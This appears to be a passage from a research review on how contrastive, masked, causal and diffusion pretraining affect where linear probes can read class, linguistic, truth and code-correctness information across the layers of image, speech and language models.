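| 1-layer decoder | 65.5 | 84.8 |
| Encoder also processes placeholders for hidden patches | 59.6 | 84.2 |
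| No augmentation | 65.7 | 84.0 |

With a one-layer decoder, the encoder has to do more of the reconstruction, and linear probes on its final states are 8 points less accurate. Fine-tuning hides this difference because it can adapt the last layers to the new task.

The placeholders matter even more. An encoder trained with them receives mostly placeholders during pretraining but none when it processes a complete photograph, so the probe reads it under conditions unfamiliar to the encoder. All the models in this table have a masked objective, yet their probe scores differ by up to 14 points, more than the 8.7 points between the contrastive and masked ViT-B models. The name of an objective is therefore a poor guide to a probe's score without the details of the training.

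Class information is also spread across more layers in MAE than in MoCo v3 or DINO, which trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. Shekhar and colleagues found that giving a linear probe the summary token from all layers, instead of only the last, raised MAE's accuracy from 67.7% to 70.1% but lowered the accuracy of the other two models by about half a point. After fine-tuning, MAE no longer benefited from the extra layers, and its states had become much more similar to those of a pretrained MoCo v3. Fine-tuning had moved the class information into the final layer, where contrastive training puts it during pretraining.

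### Shape, texture and position

Contrastive and masked pretraining also make different properties readable. Park and colleagues tested probes on photographs with replaced textures but unchanged shapes. The contrastive model relied more on shape, and the masked model more on texture. Fine-grained noise, which damages texture, lowered the masked model's accuracy more than the contrastive model's.

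Attention patterns help explain this. In the later layers of MoCo v3, each patch attended to distant parts of the photograph, and nearly all patches attended to the same places, usually an object's outline. This gave the patches similar states, which makes it easier to tell photographs apart but harder to tell locations within a photograph apart. SimMIM's patches attended mostly to their surroundings and to similar patches.

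We would therefore expect masked models to do better when a task depends on position, and Shekhar and colleagues found some evidence that they do. They froze each encoder and trained a detector on top of it to find and outline objects. MAE had an average precision of 30.3 in detection, compared with 28.8 for MoCo v3. Its advantage came from small objects, where it scored 18.7 against 15.5, and it was slightly worse on large ones. DINO did better than MAE when it was trained on crops of several sizes, but scored 30.0 without them. The detector was much more complex than a linear probe, so these results show what information the encoders retained but not whether a linear probe could read it.

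In another experiment, the researchers tested what the encoders had discarded by training an image generator to reconstruct photographs from an encoder's summary token. The generator produced some animals facing left and some facing right when given a MoCo v3 or DINO token for an animal facing left, but it kept the original direction when given an MAE token.

MAE's training also flips photographs at random, so flipping alone doesn't make a model lose information about which way an animal faces. MAE must reconstruct the flipped photograph, which requires that information. In contrastive training, one copy of a photograph may be flipped and the other not, so the animal's direction doesn't help to match them.

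Contrastive methods depend far more on augmentation than MAE does. He and colleagues cite an earlier finding that using only crops lowered the accuracy of SimCLR, another contrastive method, by 28 points. MAE normally uses only crops and flips, and adding colour changes lowered its linear probe score by 1.6 points. Removing augmentation altogether lowered the probe score by 7.8 points, but the score after fine-tuning fell by only 0.9.

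Random masks seem to have some of the same effects as augmentations. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) compared drawing new masks throughout training with keeping them fixed. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, drawing new masks raised linear-probe accuracy by nearly 18 points. The comparison used one random seed, but the difference is large.

Park and colleagues trained models on a weighted sum of the contrastive and masked losses. Some of these models beat models trained on either loss alone, both under a linear probe and after fine-tuning. With a weight of 0.2 on the contrastive loss, the early layers behaved like those of a masked model and the later layers like those of a contrastive model.

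### Predicting something more meaningful than pixels

By 2022, researchers had largely closed the gap on ImageNet by changing what masked models predict. *Stare at What You See* (2022) lists linear-probe scores for ViT-B encoders. SimMIM, which predicts pixels, scored 56.7%. MVP and MILAN are masked methods based on CLIP, a contrastive model trained to match images with their captions. They scored 75.4% and 78.9%, close to MoCo v3 (76.7%) and DINO (78.2%).

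This shows that a model trained with masking can have a highly readable final layer, but part of the improvement comes from another model's contrastive training. Replacing pixels with discrete tokens is not enough to raise the probe score. When He and colleagues had MAE predict tokens from a compression network that didn't use captions, its score fell from 73.5% to 71.6%.

Causal models also benefit from predicting tokens that reflect an image's content instead of pixels. *Rejuvenating image-GPT as Strong Visual Representation Learners* (2023) made this change and found that tokens derived from models such as CLIP worked best.

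### Predicting the next pixel

In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020) trained the original image GPT, a causal Transformer, to predict the pixels of a photograph in sequence, row by row. They first shrank each photograph to 32 by 32 pixels and reduced its colours to a palette of 512. To probe a layer, they averaged its states over all positions.

Probe accuracy rose until about the middle of the network and then fell. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, probing the last layer instead of the best one lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The researchers suggest that the first half of the network gathers information about the whole image and the second half uses it to predict the next pixel. This could explain the fall in accuracy, since only the first task resembles recognising an object.

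"Generative Pretraining from Pixels" gives one of the most direct comparisons of causal and masked training, because it uses the same 48-layer network for both. On CIFAR-10, the masked model's probe score was lower at every layer. On ImageNet, the causal model reached 60.3% at its best layer, and the masked model scored 6 points lower. After fine-tuning, the masked model was slightly ahead, with 66.5% against 66.3%. The small text models in the previous section showed the same reversal.

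However, the masked model's task may have been too easy. Its training hid only 15% of pixels, the same share that BERT uses for words, and a missing pixel is usually easy to guess from its neighbours. Kaiming He and colleagues found that their probe score fell from 73.5% to as low as 54.6% when they hid too few patches, while fine-tuned accuracy changed much less. The 6-point gap could therefore be due to the masking rate as much as to the direction of prediction.

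Linear probes also tend to work best before the last layer in later causal image models. In *GIVT* (2023), layers 10 to 20 worked well on every dataset tested. *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024) reports gains from probing layers shallower than the last.

Since then, mostly scale and efficiency have changed. Yan, Liang and colleagues measured how next-pixel prediction improves with computing power in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025). They estimate that a model would need about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to reach a probe accuracy of around 80% on ImageNet. MAE reached what they describe as comparable performance with 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 2,000 times fewer. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the models they trained, but next-pixel prediction clearly takes a lot of computation to make object classes readable.

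The largest image GPT needed 6.8 billion parameters to reach 68.7% on ImageNet with a linear probe on a single layer. *Parallel Rollout Approximation for Pixel-Space Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) reports a similar 68.8% for PRA-L, another causal model built to generate images. It also reports that PRA-L did substantially better than a diffusion model that works on pixels.

### Noise level in diffusion models

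An image diffusion model learns to remove noise at many levels, from faint to strong enough to hide the picture completely, so a researcher who probes one must choose a noise level as well as a layer. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested combinations of the two in *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners*. They added a chosen amount of noise to each photograph, ran the network once, and fitted a linear probe to each layer. The network was a U-Net, which shrinks an image and then enlarges it.

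The best layers were in the middle of the enlarging half, and the best noise level was low but above zero. The network was trained on noisy images, so adding a little noise to a test photograph makes it more like the training data. Too much noise destroys the details that a probe needs. At the best setting, the stronger of two models scored 95.9% on CIFAR-10, between the 94.0% and 96.4% of two SimCLR models. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it scored 50.0%, while a smaller SimCLR model scored 53.5%.

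Low noise has also worked best in later studies. In *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), probes on a diffusion model classified plankton species most accurately around step 25 of the noise schedule, and accuracy dropped sharply at high noise levels. The exact level may not matter much within the low range. In a transformer trained with 1,000 noise steps, Chen, Liu and colleagues got between 64.2% and 65.0% on ImageNet at every level they tried from step 0 to step 80.

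The noise used in training also affects probe accuracy. When Chen, Liu and colleagues changed the noise schedule so that the model spent less time on very noisy images, probe accuracy rose from 59.0% to 63.4%, even though its generated images got worse. Training with a single noise level still gave 61.5%, compared with 64.5% for many levels. This suggests that most of the readable information comes from denoising itself, and that varying the noise level works like data augmentation.

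Xiang and colleagues found that better image generators usually have more readable states, at least until the probe scores begin to decline late in training, but Chen, Liu and colleagues found no such relation. The first study mostly compared versions of similar models, while the second changed the design itself. For example, generators often receive the class of the desired image as an input, which reduces their need to infer it. Removing this input made the generated images worse but raised probe accuracy from 57.5% to about 62%.

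How the model represents the image can matter more than any of these choices. The probe scored 23.6% when noise was added directly to full-size pixels, and about 65% when each patch was first compressed from 768 numbers to a few dozen or fewer. Noise added after compression affects whole patches, and the network can't remove it by averaging nearby pixels.

The prediction target can strongly affect what a probe can read. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared pixel models that predict the clean image with ones that predict a mixture of image and noise. On half-noised images, probe accuracy at the best layer was 35.1% for the first kind and 6.8% for the second. One likely reason is that a network that must output the noise has to carry it through every layer, and random noise takes up a lot of room in the state.

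Predicting noise should lower probe scores less when each patch contains fewer numbers. In the compressed space used by Chen, Liu and colleagues, predicting the noise gave a slightly better probe score than predicting the clean data, 65.1% against 62.4%. The 2026 study also trained models on DINO vectors instead of pixels, and a probe scored 81.1% even when the target included noise. But classes are already easy to read from DINO vectors, so much of that score may come from the input.

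With 20 layers and 10 noise levels, there are 200 possible settings, so selecting one on separate data matters even more than when only the layer varies.

*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) notes that in earlier work, the useful layers and noise levels also varied by task. The paper probes a planner for self-driving cars to predict how good a route will be before the model has finished generating it. Probes could similarly monitor a text diffusion model's states before its answer is complete.

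### Speech models

The speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM all hide stretches of a recording during training, so their losses can be compared under similar masking. wav2vec 2.0 uses a contrastive task in which it is trained to pick the correct sound code for each hidden moment from a set that includes codes from elsewhere in the recording. HuBERT predicts which cluster of similar sounds the hidden moment belongs to, much as BERT predicts a word. WavLM does the same, but its training also mixes in noise or a second voice.

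Pasad, Chou and Livescu examined wav2vec 2.0 layer by layer in 2021. Its states became less similar to the raw sound through the lower layers, then more similar again near the top. Information about phonemes and words was highest in the layers between. In a later comparison, Pasad, Shi and Livescu found that this information stayed high closer to the last layer in HuBERT and WavLM. WavLM's lower layers tend to be more useful for identifying the speaker. The two layer-by-layer studies relied largely on canonical correlation rather than probe accuracy on new examples.

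A contrastive loss therefore doesn't guarantee that meaning will be most readable in the last layers. MoCo v3 is trained to match whole photographs, whereas wav2vec 2.0 is trained to identify a brief sound. In later rounds of training, HuBERT is trained to predict clusters of its own earlier hidden states, and these clusters correspond more closely to phonemes than raw sound does. As with masked image models, the last layers seem to reflect whatever the model is trained to predict.

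### How far the results carry over to text

The advantage of contrastive models on ImageNet is unlikely to transfer directly to probes for truth. Cropping a photograph of a dog or changing its colours usually leaves a dog, so the augmentations preserve the property that the probe is tested on. Similar changes to text can reverse its truth. If a training procedure makes a second copy of "Rome is not in Spain" by deleting a random word, it may pair this true sentence with the false "Rome is in Spain". Contrastive training would then push the model to represent the two sentences similarly, which could make truth harder for a linear probe to read.

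The weak probe scores of masked image models may not transfer to text models either. Kaiming He and colleagues point out that a missing word carries much more meaning than a missing patch of pixels, so masked text models may be closer to the image models that predict meaningful targets. Their probe scores can still fall in the last layers, as they did in Alajrami and Aletras's experiments, so the layer where scores peak seems to carry over better than the size of the gap.

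The effect of placeholders could also differ between text models. BERT's training replaces only about 12% of tokens with placeholders, so a complete sentence is close to its usual input. A text diffusion model whose masking rate varies evenly from 0 to 100% receives placeholders for half of its tokens on average, so a complete sentence is less typical. A probe on such a model might work better with some tokens masked, as probes on image diffusion models work better with a little noise. But masking could hide the word that makes a statement false, so researchers would need to vary which tokens they mask as well as how many.

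## Comparisons of released language models: depth and denoising

The matched text models in the earlier experiments had at most about a billion parameters. Training larger ones just to compare them is expensive, so researchers usually study models that developers have already released. These studies can show whether a pattern holds across many models and where probes work best in each. They can't isolate the effect of the objective, because released models also differ in data, size, architecture and post-training (instruction tuning and reinforcement learning).

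*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) fitted linear probes to every layer of 25 released models. They include BERT Base, an encoder with 110 million parameters trained on about 12.6 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5 7B, a causal decoder with 69 times as many parameters trained on over 1,400 times as many tokens. GPT-2 Small is much closer to BERT Base in size and training data, but the main results average GPT-2's scores with those of decoders trained on trillions of tokens.

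Some results held despite these differences. In English, probes for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, were about 90% to 100% accurate at every depth in both encoders and decoders. Probes for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") became less accurate with depth, most steeply in encoders. But the base-form probes had near-zero selectivity, meaning they did little better than probes trained on random labels.

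The steep fall in encoders seems to conflict with Voita and colleagues' finding that a masked model regains token identity in its top layers. Word frequency may explain the difference, because Voita and colleagues used only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, whereas rare words caused most of the errors in Li and Subramani's probes.

### Choosing a depth

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked which of BERT's layers hold which linguistic properties. They froze the 24-layer version, trained classifiers for eight tasks, and located each property in two ways. The first was to train a classifier on a learned weighted average of all the layers. The second was to train a series of classifiers, each on the layers up to a given depth, and measure how much each extra layer improved the score. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these improvements.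 For example, if the score rises by 6 points at layer 2 and by 2 points at layer 10, the average is (2 × 6 + 10 × 2)/8 = 4.

In both methods, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", classifiers on the lower layers labelled Toronto as a city. The label changed to a sports team only after the model had identified Toronto as what "he" had "smoked".

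The two methods gave different depths. For many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, but the largest learned weights fell on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that a classifier can label many easy examples correctly using simple cues in the early layers. In the 12-layer version of BERT, the properties appeared in the same general order and at roughly the same relative depths, which supports comparing models by relative depth. *Derivational Probing* (2025) later found a similar progression within grammar, with BERT's lower layers representing the structure of individual phrases and its higher layers linking those phrases to the main verb.

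In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's states as features for 32 tasks that involved classifying, grouping or ranking texts. In nearly every task, some earlier layer beat the last one. The average advantage was 2 to 16 points, and the best layer was often near the middle. This held for the causal Transformers Pythia and Llama 3, for BERT, and for Mamba, which predicts the next token but keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

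The models differed more in how widely each layer spread out the states of a text's tokens. Skean and colleagues measured this spread as the entropy of the matrix of dot products between the states, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue's share of the sum of the eigenvalues. If all the states point in the same direction, the entropy is 0. Four states of equal length at right angles to each other give log 4. The entropy dipped sharply in Pythia's middle layers but stayed high in every layer of BERT.

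Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to causal training. They also found it in AIM, a causal image model, but not in four image models with other objectives. However, several results suggest that the objective isn't the only cause:

- Mamba's entropy varied less with depth than Pythia's, although both predict the next token.
- Larger Pythia models had deeper dips, and the Pythia model in the comparison had nearly four times as many parameters as BERT.
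- A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training in maths had higher entropy than the original.
- Li and Subramani found a sharp mid-layer compression in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but only a gradual one in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. All six families are causal.

The sharp compression coincided with extremely large values in a few coordinates, up to about 8,000 in a small Qwen2.5 model, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Li and Subramani's probes remained accurate in the compressed layers. This makes sense because a linear probe can give a huge coordinate a small weight and still read the others.

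### Which part of a layer to probe

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran over 54,000 probe evaluations on nine causal models with 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They averaged each text's token states and fitted linear probes for 24 classification tasks in 31 languages.

Most studies probe only the hidden state a layer outputs, but each layer computes that output in several steps. It normalises the incoming hidden state, applies attention and adds the result to the hidden state. It then repeats these steps with a small feedforward network in place of attention. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight points within each layer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each choice gained over probing the last layer's hidden state.

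| Where the probe reads | Average gain | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at 60% depth | 0.5 | −1.1 to 1.3 |
| Second normalisation at 60% depth | 2.4 | 2.0 to 3.5 |
| Best layer and point for each model | 2.9 | 2.0 to 4.1 |

In eight of the nine models, the best point to probe was the output of the second normalisation. The best depth for this point was about 70% in Qwen3 and about 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, so Odonnat and colleagues propose always probing it at 60%, which is layer 19 in a 32-layer model. On average, this rule recovered 86% of the gain from the best location. Picking the best layer for each model but always probing the hidden state recovered only 39%, so changing the layer alone helps much less than also changing the point within it.

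One possible reason is that a linear probe can't itself normalise a state. In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, normalisation made truth linearly readable.

Across individual tasks and models, the rule beat the last hidden state in 78% of cases. It may do less well on new tasks, because Odonnat and colleagues derived it from the same models and tasks they used to report the gains. All nine models are causal, so the rule may not suit masked or diffusion models. The best depth for truth could also differ from the best depth for topic or sentiment.

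The same paper's image experiments weaken the case that causal training explains why middle layers do best. On some datasets, earlier layers outperformed the last one even in image models that were not causal. The gain from choosing the best location was smaller in model families with more pretraining. However, with only four families, Odonnat and colleagues could not separate the effect of pretraining amount from differences in objective, architecture or data quality.

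### LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Dream

Diffusion language models allow a more specific comparison because developers have built them in two ways. LLaDA-8B's developers used a diffusion objective to train it from scratch, while Dream-7B's developers used one to further train the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a causal model. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares all three models.

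One study measured the cosine similarity between each token's states after consecutive layers. This is 1 if the two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 across layers 1 to 13, then declined, and was lowest in layers 24 to 31. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau, and its similarity dropped as early as layers 2 to 6. Dream's pattern closely followed Qwen2.5's, despite Dream's diffusion training.

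The same split appeared when Goel and colleagues compared the states of neighbouring tokens within a layer. In the lower half of LLaDA, their similarity was above 0.9. In Qwen2.5 and Dream, the state changed considerably from one token to the next at every depth.

If a layer barely changes the state, a model should be able to do without it. To test this, Goel and colleagues removed the layers with the highest similarity, never two in a row, and passed the previous layer's state directly to the next layer. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

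| Layers skipped | LLaDA, instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | Dream, instruction-tuned | Dream, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 82% | 91% | 101% |
| 4 | 94% | 42% | 18% | 68% |
| 6 | 94% | 6% | 4% | 22% |

LLaDA kept 94% of its accuracy with six of its 32 layers skipped, while Qwen2.5 kept 42% with four of its 28 skipped. On three other maths and programming benchmarks, LLaDA kept 83% to 97% with six layers skipped, and Qwen2.5 kept 3% to 5%. The choice of layers mattered even for LLaDA. When the researchers skipped eight layers and allowed consecutive ones, its GSM8K accuracy fell to 40% of the original, compared with 94% when they didn't allow consecutive ones.

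Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training partly reorganised Dream, because its base version tolerated skipping four or more layers better than Qwen2.5 did. But they compared a base version of Dream with an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5. When both models were instruction-tuned, Dream did worse than Qwen2.5 on all four benchmarks with four layers skipped. These results give little reason to think that diffusion training made Dream more tolerant of skipping.

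### One coordinate in LLaDA

LLaDA and Qwen2.5 have different developers, data and numbers of layers, so their objectives may not explain the contrast. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) provide better evidence in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*. They compared LLaDA with Llama 3.1 8B, which has nearly the same architecture, and then trained a matched pair of small models.

They also measured similarity between all pairs of layers, not only consecutive ones. Small changes between consecutive layers can add up, since a similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18°, and after a dozen layers the state could in principle point in any direction. But LLaDA's early layers remained almost identical even when more than 15 layers apart. In Llama, the early layers were distinct and the later ones were more alike. Dream's similarities looked almost the same as Qwen2.5's,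 as Goel and colleagues had also found.

Much of the similarity between LLaDA's layers came from a single coordinate, which had a very large value for every token through the first half of the network. When Conzelmann and colleagues left it out of the calculation, LLaDA's layers looked less alike, though still more alike than Llama's. Removing the coordinate from the network itself lowered LLaDA's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K problems from 83% to 0% and made the model repeat the same word over and over. Removing Llama's largest coordinate lowered its accuracy by only 4 points.

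For the matched pair, the researchers trained two 160-million-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, one with a causal objective and one with a diffusion objective. The table gives the average similarity within two groups of layers.

| Model | First four layers | Last four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.877 | 0.787 |
| Causal | 0.818 | 0.829 |

The difference is in the same direction as the one between LLaDA and Llama. Each average covers 16 pairs of layers, so it must include the four pairs of a layer with itself, whose similarity is always 1. Without those, the averages for the first four layers would be about 0.84 and 0.76, so the gap is somewhat larger than it looks. But the small diffusion model had no dominant coordinate. This comparison therefore supports the claim that diffusion training makes early layers more alike, but doesn't show that it produces LLaDA's extreme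 version of this pattern.

### Why similarity isn't readability

Cosine similarity measures how much a layer changes the direction of a state. A layer can change the direction only slightly and still change a probe's accuracy a lot, or the reverse.

LLaDA's dominant coordinate could hide changes in the other coordinates when states are compared by cosine similarity. Suppose one coordinate of a state is always 50, and 100 others have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If a layer replaced all 100 with new, unrelated values, the cosine similarity between the states before and after the layer would still be about 2,500/2,600 ≈ 0.96. A probe could lose everything it had been reading from those 100 coordinates, even though the state seemed to barely change.

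A small change to a state can also make a property readable by a linear probe. For example, a state of norm 10 might contain two random bits, and a layer might write their exclusive-or into an empty coordinate as +1 or −1. The cosine similarity between the old and new states is then 10/√101 ≈ 0.995, but the best possible accuracy of a linear probe for the exclusive-or rises from 75% to 100%.

Finally, a layer could rotate every state by 90° in the same way. The similarity would then be 0, but a newly fitted linear probe would do exactly as well as before.

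The similarity results suggest that probe scores might change little across LLaDA's first 13 layers, and that a probing depth that works for Qwen2.5 might work better for Dream than for LLaDA. Goel and colleagues fitted no probes, so they didn't test either idea. They also note that cosine similarity doesn't measure what information a state contains.

Two models that show a similar pattern may still process text differently. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a hidden state from a small number of features, and replaced the original states with the rebuilt ones. This usually made Qwen2.5's predictions worse, but in Dream's early layers it could make predictions better. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers scored Dream on masked tokens and Qwen2.5 on next tokens, but it suggests that diffusion training changed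 how Dream's early layers work.

### Probing during denoising

A researcher who probes a diffusion language model has to choose a denoising step as well as a layer, as with image diffusion models. Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, masked 40% of the tokens in short Wikipedia passages and had LLaDA-8B restore them in 32 steps. At each step, Lu applied linear probes to the final layer's states at the masked positions, where the diffusion loss applies. The table gives the probes' percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs.

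| Property of the missing token | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9 | 60.2 |
| Broad category of meaning | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Exact token | 13.4 | 15.5 |

Each score rose by only 2 to 3 points. For parts of speech, the standard deviation between runs was 3 to 4 points, so there may be no real improvement. One likely reason for the small gains is that 60% of the passage was visible from the start. LLaDA's predictions for most words also stopped changing early, on average after about four steps for nouns and about five for function words such as "the" and "of".

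The scores for exact tokens are low partly because a third of the missing tokens never appeared in the probe's training data, so the probe could not have learned to name them. On tokens it had seen, its final accuracy was 23.4%. That is still far below the score for parts of speech, but there are thousands of possible tokens and only a few parts of speech.

Timing may matter more when a model writes a whole text. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, used sparse autoencoders to find features for topic, sentiment and style in four diffusion models, then tracked these features as the models generated text. In the deepest layer they examined in MDLM (124 million parameters), the topic features completed half of their growth within the first 2% of generation, and the sentiment features within the first 23%. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features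 came in the first eighth of generation, while topic and style developed more gradually. In Dream, all three kinds of feature grew only in the last quarter.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that Dream's delay comes from its causal starting weights. This is plausible, but they had no version of Dream trained from scratch for comparison. They also measured how strongly features were active, and a probe might read a property well before its features reach half their final strength. Still, a monitor that reads an answer early in denoising could work on one diffusion model and fail on another, so researchers would need to choose the step separately for each model.

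### What the current objective leaves out

Dream and LLaDA both fill in masked tokens, but their layers behave differently. Dream's layers resemble those of the causal model it was initialised from. The encoders that Touchent and de la Clergerie trained with a causal detour also kept traces of an earlier objective. A model's current objective can therefore be a poor predictor of how its states are organised.

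A model's name doesn't reliably show how it was trained either. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) lists LLaDA-8B and the 7-billion-parameter LLaDA-MoE as models trained from scratch. But *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes diffusion models with up to 100 billion parameters that were converted from causal models.

The order in which a model writes is no more reliable. *MDPO* (2025) found that on maths problems, Dream was more confident about the earlier masked tokens, as a causal model might be, whereas LLaDA was confident about both early and late ones. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) found nearly the opposite in its tests, where LLaDA wrote mostly from left to right and Dream was more flexible. It attributes the difference to the training data and, above all, to each model's rules for choosing which tokens to fill in first.

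Some evidence suggests that the current objective matters more than this. When Zhou and colleagues matched features between models, MDLM's were more similar to Dream's (average cosine similarity 0.23) than to SEDD's (0.08). MDLM and Dream use the same kind of loss but differ greatly in size, while MDLM and SEDD share their architecture and data but use different diffusion losses. To interpret these numbers, we would need to know how similar the features are between two MDLM models trained with different random seeds.

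Two pairs of released models would be useful for testing how diffusion training affects probes. Dream was initialized from Qwen2.5's weights, so fitting the same probes to both would show the effect of later diffusion training, combined with any effect of the extra data. LLaDA and Llama 3.1 have similar architectures but were trained on different data, so comparing them would give a rougher estimate of the effect of diffusion training from the start. A probe that scored the same on Dream and Qwen2.5 might still fail on LLaDA.

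## Truth probes on models with different objectives

The matched text models described earlier show how the objective affects what probes can read about grammar, word identity and topic, but no one probed them for truth. The evidence on truth comes from released models. One study from 2022 covers masked, causal and encoder-decoder models, and one from 2026 covers diffusion and causal models that write code. Most other studies include only causal models, but they are useful for showing how much probe scores vary when the objective stays the same.

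### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read answers from hidden states without labelled examples. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", exactly one of which is true.

The researchers record the last token's hidden state for each text. They subtract the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the sum of two losses, averaged over all questions:

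- **Consistency:** [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- **Confidence:** min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is 0 whenever the two probabilities add up to 1, so the probe could minimize it by always answering 0.5. The confidence loss discourages this because it is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. A probe that gives both texts a probability of 0 has a confidence loss of 0, but its consistency loss is 1.

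Swapping true and false changes neither of CCS's losses, so CCS doesn't reveal which side is "true". Burns and colleagues scored both ways of assigning the labels and kept the better one, so accuracy on a test set can't fall below 50%.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compares CCS on ten datasets with each model's own answers and with an ordinary linear probe trained on labels. The table gives average accuracy in percent. It leaves out a sixth model, T0, whose training included nine of the ten datasets.

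| Model | Pretraining | Model's own answers | CCS | Supervised linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Masked | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | Masked | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | Causal | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | Denoising (encoder-decoder) | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | T5, then tuned to answer questions | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |

GPT-J, the causal model, has the lowest supervised score, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the objective. The two masked models differ by 6.3 points, while GPT-J is only 1.7 points below the weaker of them. GPT-J also has 6 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the largest RoBERTa. Tuning can also change scores by several points. UnifiedQA scored 5.2 points higher than T5, and Burns and colleagues had fine-tuned both masked models on MNLI, the inference task described earlier, so that these models could answer questions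 at all.

Another problem is that the scores come from the last layer, although CCS worked better in the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA. Skean and colleagues found that earlier layers often beat the last one on other tasks, so the choice of layer alone could change how the models rank.

Four of the ten datasets ask about a text's sentiment or topic, and on these the supervised probe didn't need to detect truth. It received the model's states for two versions of the text, one with each proposed answer, and had separate weights for each, so it could answer "Is this review positive?" by reading the review's sentiment. CCS can't do this, because a sentiment direction would give both versions the same probability and violate consistency. It has to detect whether the proposed answer fits the review, which is closer to a test of truth. Under CCS, DeBERTa beats GPT-J by 17 points, but it also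 beats RoBERTa, the other masked model, by 16.

The appendix includes a test of DeBERTa without the MNLI tuning. On Amazon reviews, with the proposed label in the middle of the prompt, CCS reached 93.7%, nearly the same as with tuning. The model's output at the last token gave only 71.6%. A probe can therefore read the answer from a masked model's last layer at a visible token, even though the training loss mostly rewards predicting hidden ones. But the test covered only one easy sentiment task.

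Another test showed that a probe's accuracy can depend on which part of the model it reads. Researchers put absurd answers before each question, such as that telescopes work by emitting beams from the eye. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder's states but rose slightly on the encoder's, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Prefixes with correct answers had similar effects, so UnifiedQA may have become less accurate because the prompt was unfamiliar, not because it was imitating falsehoods.

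### Code correctness in diffusion models

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied six diffusion models that write programs. They labelled a program correct if it passed its unit tests. To fit a probe, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each program, then subtracted the mean state of failing programs from the mean state of passing ones. They compared only programs written for the same problem, so the probe couldn't score well just by recognising easy problems.

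The table gives each model's AUROC at its best layer in the original comparison. Most of these models began as causal models.

| Diffusion model | Initial weights | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-flash | Causal model | 0.81 |
| DiffuCoder-7B and Dream-Coder-7B | Causal Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.76–0.78 |
| LLaDA2.0-mini | Causal model | 0.74 |
| UltraLLaDA-8B | LLaDA-8B, trained with diffusion from scratch | 0.72 |
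| Stable-DiffCoder-8B | Causal Seed-Coder | 0.67 |

The probe's result on the only model without causal pretraining falls within the range of the other five. One model isn't enough to show whether training with diffusion from the start makes a difference, and causal pretraining may account for much of what the probe reads in those five. Diffusion can be a small part of a converted model's training. According to *MDPO*, Dream-7B was trained on 580 billion tokens with the diffusion objective, after 18 trillion tokens of causal pretraining as Qwen2.5.

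Miglani and colleagues also probed three causal models. The probe on Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.677 on the same programming benchmark. On a different set of software tasks, the probe on Qwen3-Coder scored 0.70 and the one on GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.56.

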